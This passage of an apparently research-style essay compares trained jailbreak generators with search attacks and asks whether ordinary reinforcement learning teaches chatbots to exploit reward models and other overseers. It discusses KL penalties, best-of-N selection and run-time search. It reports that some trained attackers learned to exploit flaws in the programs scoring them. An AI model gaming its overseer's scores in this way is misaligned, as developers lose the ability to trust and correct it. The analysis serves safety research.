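A generator's total computation includes its training. With $N$ requests and $K$ tries each, the generator uses $T + NKg$ and search uses $Ns$, where $T$, $g$ and $s$ are again the computation for training, one generated attack and one search. Suppose training takes 100 GPU-hours and a search takes 20 minutes on one GPU. Training then uses as much computation as 300 searches, so a comparison on 40 requests gives the generator at least 7.5 times as much computation as search. Replies from the target during training should count too, since a commercial provider may charge for them or notice them.

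Held-out requests should come from both an unused part of the training collection and a different collection, because the two can rank attackers differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their attacker with SEMA, which writes all its turns before seeing any reply. Both had trained on requests from AdvBench. Against the chatbot Gemma-2-9B, SEMA scored 96.6 percent and their attacker 88.3 percent on AdvBench requests that their attacker had not trained on. On HarmBench requests, SEMA scored 75.5 percent and their attacker 86.0 percent.

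Judge error matters most when a defence looks strong. If a judge catches a share $c$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $w$ of harmless ones, and flags a share $m$ overall, the true share of harmful replies is

$$p = \frac{m-w}{c-w}.$$

With $c = 0.90$ and $w = 0.02$, a measured rate of 3 percent means a true rate of about 1.1 percent, and two thirds of the flagged replies are false alarms. A measured rate of 50 percent means a true rate of about 55 percent, a much smaller relative error. Testers should estimate $c$ and $w$ separately for each attack by having people label a sample of replies, including some the judge did not flag. IHO's human check shows how much the error can differ between attacks.

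Safety figures should also be reported with a measure of unnecessary refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite figures in which a co-training method called AdvGame cut the attack success rate on DAN to 10.3 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for their own method. AdvGame's defender answered only 81.2 percent of the harmless requests in one test, while theirs answered 93.6 percent. But in another test of harmless requests, AdvGame's defender answered 94.4 percent and theirs answered 88.8 percent, so it isn't clear whether AdvGame's lower attack success rate comes from refusing more.

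Adversarial training needs several runs because its results vary widely. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the attacker's head start, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8 to 32.1 percent, but with a standard deviation of 16.9 points across three runs. Published figures for the same method can also differ. Liu and colleagues report a 22.2 percent attack success rate on DAN for their 7-billion-parameter defender, while Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 36.6 percent for the same method and base model, perhaps from a different version.

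Testers who measure variety by counting distinct successful attacks should also report how they grouped them. Kwon and colleagues' cross-attack test can also compare a generator with a search. A tester can tune one copy of the model on the generator's successful attacks and another on the search's, then run both methods against each copy. If tuning on the generator's attacks stops the search, but tuning on the search's attacks doesn't stop the generator, the generator has probably covered more of the model's weaknesses. Both copies need the same number of training examples, and a third copy tuned only on ordinary refusals would show how much refusal training helps without either set of attacks.

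## What attack generators suggest about loopholes learned in training

Ordinary training can also unintentionally teach a model to fool another network. A chatbot learns partly from scores given by an overseer, which may be a person, a program or a second network, and every overseer makes mistakes. The chatbot's response is the overseer's input, so a bad response that gets a high score is an adversarial example. Some researchers argue that training finds milder loopholes than an attacker would, because it adjusts one set of weights for all inputs instead of optimizing each response. The evidence on trained attackers supports this argument for bizarre exploits that work on a single input, but much less for simple exploits that work on many. A model that searches while it answers may also find the bizarre ones.

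### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) brought this distinction into the debate about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each situation as it arises, like a chess program searching through possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns from past solutions and predicts an answer in one pass.

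Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to fail differently. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can find a plan unlike anything it has done before, so its behaviour depends almost entirely on its goal. An amortized optimizer can only generalize from its training, so its behaviour in new situations is "likely to concentrate around previous behaviour". Developers can influence that behaviour through the training data as well as the reward. A later commentary, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, treats the two as ends of a spectrum, which fits the many systems that mix them.

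A reader's comment on Millidge's essay gives an example in which both use the same overseer, a reward model, which is a network that predicts how people would rate a response. One system writes $N$ responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest score, a direct method known as best-of-$N$. Another uses reinforcement learning to change the chatbot's weights until a single response usually scores well. If $S(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the two solve

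$$\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} S(x,y) \quad \text{and} \quad \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[S(x,y)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the chatbot with weights $\theta$. The expression on the right is an attack generator's objective with the overseer as the target.

### The argument from amortization

Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that training lacks the adversaries that computer security faces. Belrose makes a related argument in a comment on *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose*. It relies on "some kind of white-box optimization", in which developers adjust a model's weights directly instead of offering it incentives from outside. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a model trained on reward need not end up pursuing reward.

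Together with Millidge's distinction, these points lead to the conclusion that attacks on single inputs overstate what training will find. That conclusion needs four premises:

- One set of weights must serve many inputs, so training can't tailor an exploit to each one.
- The model has to produce an exploit by chance before reward can reinforce it.
- The model starts from ordinary behaviour, and a KL penalty often keeps it nearby.
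- Training receives a score from the overseer but no gradient through it.

Davis (2024) explains in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that an evaluator that is right about nearly all natural inputs can still be unsafe for guiding "an enormous search for unnatural (highly optimized) inputs". The disagreement is about how closely reinforcement learning resembles such a search.

### The case for worrying about overseers

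*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave et al., 2023) argues that training can resemble an attack generator closely enough to be dangerous. It rates the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, because fooling the reward model raises the score that training maximizes. It rates the risk for imitation of human examples as low to medium. These ratings are subjective, and the paper concedes that the adversary may in practice be a "relatively stupid optimization process".

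A fairly simple training process can find a serious weakness. Gleave and colleagues describe an attacker trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97 percent of its games, and its exploit also worked on two other Go programs. KataGo remained vulnerable even with 10 million search steps per move, so giving an overseer more computation per decision may not remove its loopholes.

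Gleave and Millidge largely agree about imitation, where the training data stays fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, and reward determines which parts it repeats. "Previous behaviour" then includes any exploit the model has found and been rewarded for, so staying close to it is no longer much of a safeguard.

In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) puts the burden of proof on people who expect that a powerful model won't learn to do whatever scores well. Cotra argues that they are claiming "we understand a particular way in which gradient descent is consistently suboptimal", and would want to see researchers predict such failures many times before relying on one. The amortization gap is a candidate, since it is a known shortfall with known causes, but its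 size varies too much to rely on.

### Exploits that work on many inputs

Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to any response that sounds confident and 10 points to a nonsense string that differs for every prompt. A per-input search can find the string and gain 10 points. A policy that can't predict the string from the prompt will learn to sound confident and gain 2. Amortization prevents the larger exploit, but training reliably teaches the smaller one because it earns reward in every batch.

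Image generators tended towards patterns shared across images for the same reason, but some of those patterns still fooled a classifier on most photographs. IHO's text attacks often worked on requests it had never trained on. Having to work on many inputs therefore limits which exploits a network can store, but doesn't necessarily make them weak. A loophole that works on every prompt may do more harm than an extreme one that works on a single prompt.

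### Finding an exploit by chance

Sampling makes the strangest exploits practically unreachable. GCG's suffixes had a perplexity above 90,000. A language model would write a particular 20-token suffix with that perplexity with a probability of about

$$90{,}000^{-20} \approx 10^{-99}.$$

No training run will produce that string by luck, though it might produce one of the many other strings that work.

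Readable exploits are far easier to find, especially when partial success earns partial reward. Suppose an exploit needs three features, each appearing independently in 1 percent of responses. All three appear together in one response in a million. But if each feature raises the score by itself, the policy can learn them one at a time, and each takes about 100 responses to appear. IHO benefits from graded scores in the same way, because it can learn from prompts that only partly succeed.

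Developers rewarded the trained attackers in these studies for attacking, which they don't do with ordinary models. But some of the attackers trained by Kwon, Beutel, Padmakumar and their colleagues also learned an unintended behavior, exploiting flaws in the programs that scored them.

These accidents are better evidence about ordinary training than the attacks are, because any model trained on a faulty score has the same incentive to exploit its faults. They don't show how often a chatbot will learn to do this, because the attackers were already looking for unusual text and a chatbot's developer may use a better overseer than a small classifier.

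### Starting from ordinary behaviour

A KL penalty protects well against exploits that were extremely unlikely before training, but poorly against those that were merely rare. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of an exploit by $e^{\Delta R/b}$, where $\Delta R$ is its advantage in reward and $b$ is the strength of the penalty. If all ordinary responses receive the same reward and the exploit receives 1 more, its odds are multiplied by $e^{1/b}$.

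With $b = 0.005$, the penalty weight in Tava's experiments, the odds grow by a factor of about $10^{87}$. A nonsense string that started at $10^{-99}$ would still appear less than once in a trillion responses. A readable exploit that started at one in a million would grow to about 2 percent of responses even with a penalty weight of 0.1, and to 99.8 percent with a weight of 0.05. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, particularly if the policy never samples the exploit.

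Best-of-$N$ is the direct method, but it optimizes less strongly in this example. Returning one of $N$ samples makes any response at most $N$ times as likely as before. Even if the one-in-a-million exploit always got the top score, the system would need about 700,000 samples per prompt to return it half the time. Gleave and colleagues cite results in which best-of-$N$ performed about as well as reinforcement learning while staying closer to the starting model, though large values of $N$ take too much computation. Amortized optimization is therefore not always safer, because the result also depends on how strongly each method optimizes.

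### Training without the overseer's gradients

A lack of gradients seems to offer little protection on text. IHO outperformed GCG without using the target's gradients, and GCG gained little from exact gradients. Gradients matter more for images, where they guide small changes to thousands of pixels at once, but most overseers of chatbots read text.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) presents Adv-RM, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to find responses that a reward model scores highly, even though they are poor and unlike the responses it was built to score. This policy is again a deliberate attacker, but its target is the same type of overseer that developers use in ordinary training. The paper also finds that a reward model's uncertainty is an unreliable guide to the quality of more familiar responses, so penalizing uncertain scores may not be enough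 to prevent exploitation.

Access to more than gradients can help an attacker. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers that read a target agent's internal state, while earlier attackers saw only the world around it. Like those earlier attackers, a chatbot in training normally can't read its overseer's internal state. It may still know a good deal about how people and reward models judge text, and Gleave and colleagues warn against relying on an overseer's secrecy.

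### Correcting the overseer during training

Developers can also update the overseer as the policy changes. One commenter on Gleave and colleagues' essay argues that a reward model only has to judge the current policy's responses well enough, not resist every possible attack, and that people can correct it when those responses change. On this view, poor robustness mostly means that training needs more human feedback.

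However, the amount of feedback needed could become impractical. A modest number of corrections may be enough if the reward model generalizes from each one, but if people have to correct nearly every exploit separately, the policy may find new ones faster than they can respond. Kwon and colleagues' safety tuning gives some reason for concern, because fixing the loopholes one attacker had found sometimes left many that another could find.

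The same discussion includes a proposal to return the policy to an earlier checkpoint after each round of corrections and retrain it with the improved reward model. The policy would then lose the habits it learned from the old mistakes. This takes more computation, but the overseer only has to avoid falling for the same exploit twice.

Some loopholes also do little damage. In the essay's hypothetical example, a self-driving car earns 1 point for arriving and loses 10 for crashing, but it can earn 3 points for circling the block when road signs have strange stickers on them. The car would be annoying but would still avoid crashes. An overseer that makes many small errors may be good enough if it reliably recognizes catastrophic outcomes.

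Davis sees some hope of making overseers more robust, and describes an experiment in which researchers trained image classifiers to resist attack, then searched for altered images that still fooled them. The alterations were small compared with the usual distance between two photographs, yet they also changed what people reported seeing after a brief look, while random changes of the same size did not. The classifiers' remaining errors had become more like human ones. Making an overseer robust in this way would remove the exploits least like human errors, but a policy could still learn responses that fool people.

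### Models that search at run time

A model that reasons or searches before it answers can add per-input optimization to what its weights have learned. Millidge counts chain-of-thought, where a language model writes out intermediate steps, as a very basic form of direct optimization. In a comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Millidge says most of the danger lies in hybrids such as AlphaGo, whose networks suggest moves, use search to improve them, and then train on the improved moves. The networks may in this way learn an exploit that they could not have found without search.

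SPARK's output was a good starting point for a search even on images where SPARK alone was weak. Likewise, a policy that learned a mild exploit in training might provide a good starting point for a search at run time.

The effect probably depends on whether the search has access to the overseer's scores. Nasr and colleagues' search attack, which broke several defences in 2025, had feedback on its earlier attempts. A chatbot that reasons without feedback has to rely on what it learned about its overseer in training. This is roughly comparable to SPARK's repeated passes, which also lack feedback and soon stopped helping. But a reasoning model has more to draw on than SPARK because it can use general knowledge to work out how its responses will be graded.

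People disagree about whether a planning system would look for such errors. In the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, one participant argues that a planner searches for whatever its value function (a learned estimate of how good an outcome is) rates most highly, and so searches for the function's mistakes. Another replies that a system that has learned to value diamonds has reason to study geology but no reason to look for fakes that would fool it. A counterargument is that a new environment may contain convincing fakes that training never included, and a planner looking for an easy way to get diamonds could come across them.

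A search that ranks many candidates by score tends to select errors even if it isn't designed to find them. Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two vary independently, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 responses will score about 3.5 on average, half from quality and half from error, so the search still improves quality. But if the overseer occasionally makes huge errors, a larger search will increasingly select responses with those errors over better ones. A planner that generates only a few sensible candidates is less exposed to this problem, which partly supports the reply about geology.

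### An experiment to measure the difference

A direct test would give three methods the same reward model, starting chatbot and total computation, and compare the exploits they find on new prompts.

| Method | Training | Work on each new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Input search | None | Search for the response with the highest score |
| Trained policy | Reinforcement learning on the score | Write one response |
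| Policy with run-time search | Reinforcement learning on the score | Write, compare and revise responses |

People who don't know which method wrote a response would rate its true quality, $J(x,y)$, on the same scale as the reward model's score. The size of an exploit is then

$$E(x,y) = S(x,y) - J(x,y).$$

Researchers should report the average, the largest values and the share of prompts with a high score but poor quality. They should also test whether each exploit works on other prompts, because a loophole shared across prompts matters even if $E$ is modest.

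With a fixed compute budget, the number of prompts affects how long each search can run. With 1,000 GPU-hours and 1,000 prompts, input search gets one hour per prompt, while the hybrid could spend 900 hours on training and six minutes searching on each prompt. Using more prompts would shorten each search and favour the trained policy, so testing with only one number of prompts wouldn't be enough.

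The policy should train on ordinary requests with no instruction to attack. Comparing it with a second copy rewarded for finding exploits would show how much deliberate attack training adds. The run-time search also needs two versions, one that sees the reward model's scores and one that doesn't. For input search, researchers should use the best available methods, because a weak search could make the policy's exploits look close to the worst possible. They should also include a method restricted to readable text.

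If input search finds much larger exploits than the trained policy does, even when restricted to readable text, that supports the argument from amortization. If it finds them only when it can use gibberish, the policy's ordinary starting behaviour probably provides most of the protection. If the policy can find exploits about as large by searching at run time, a developer can't judge the finished system by testing its one-pass responses.
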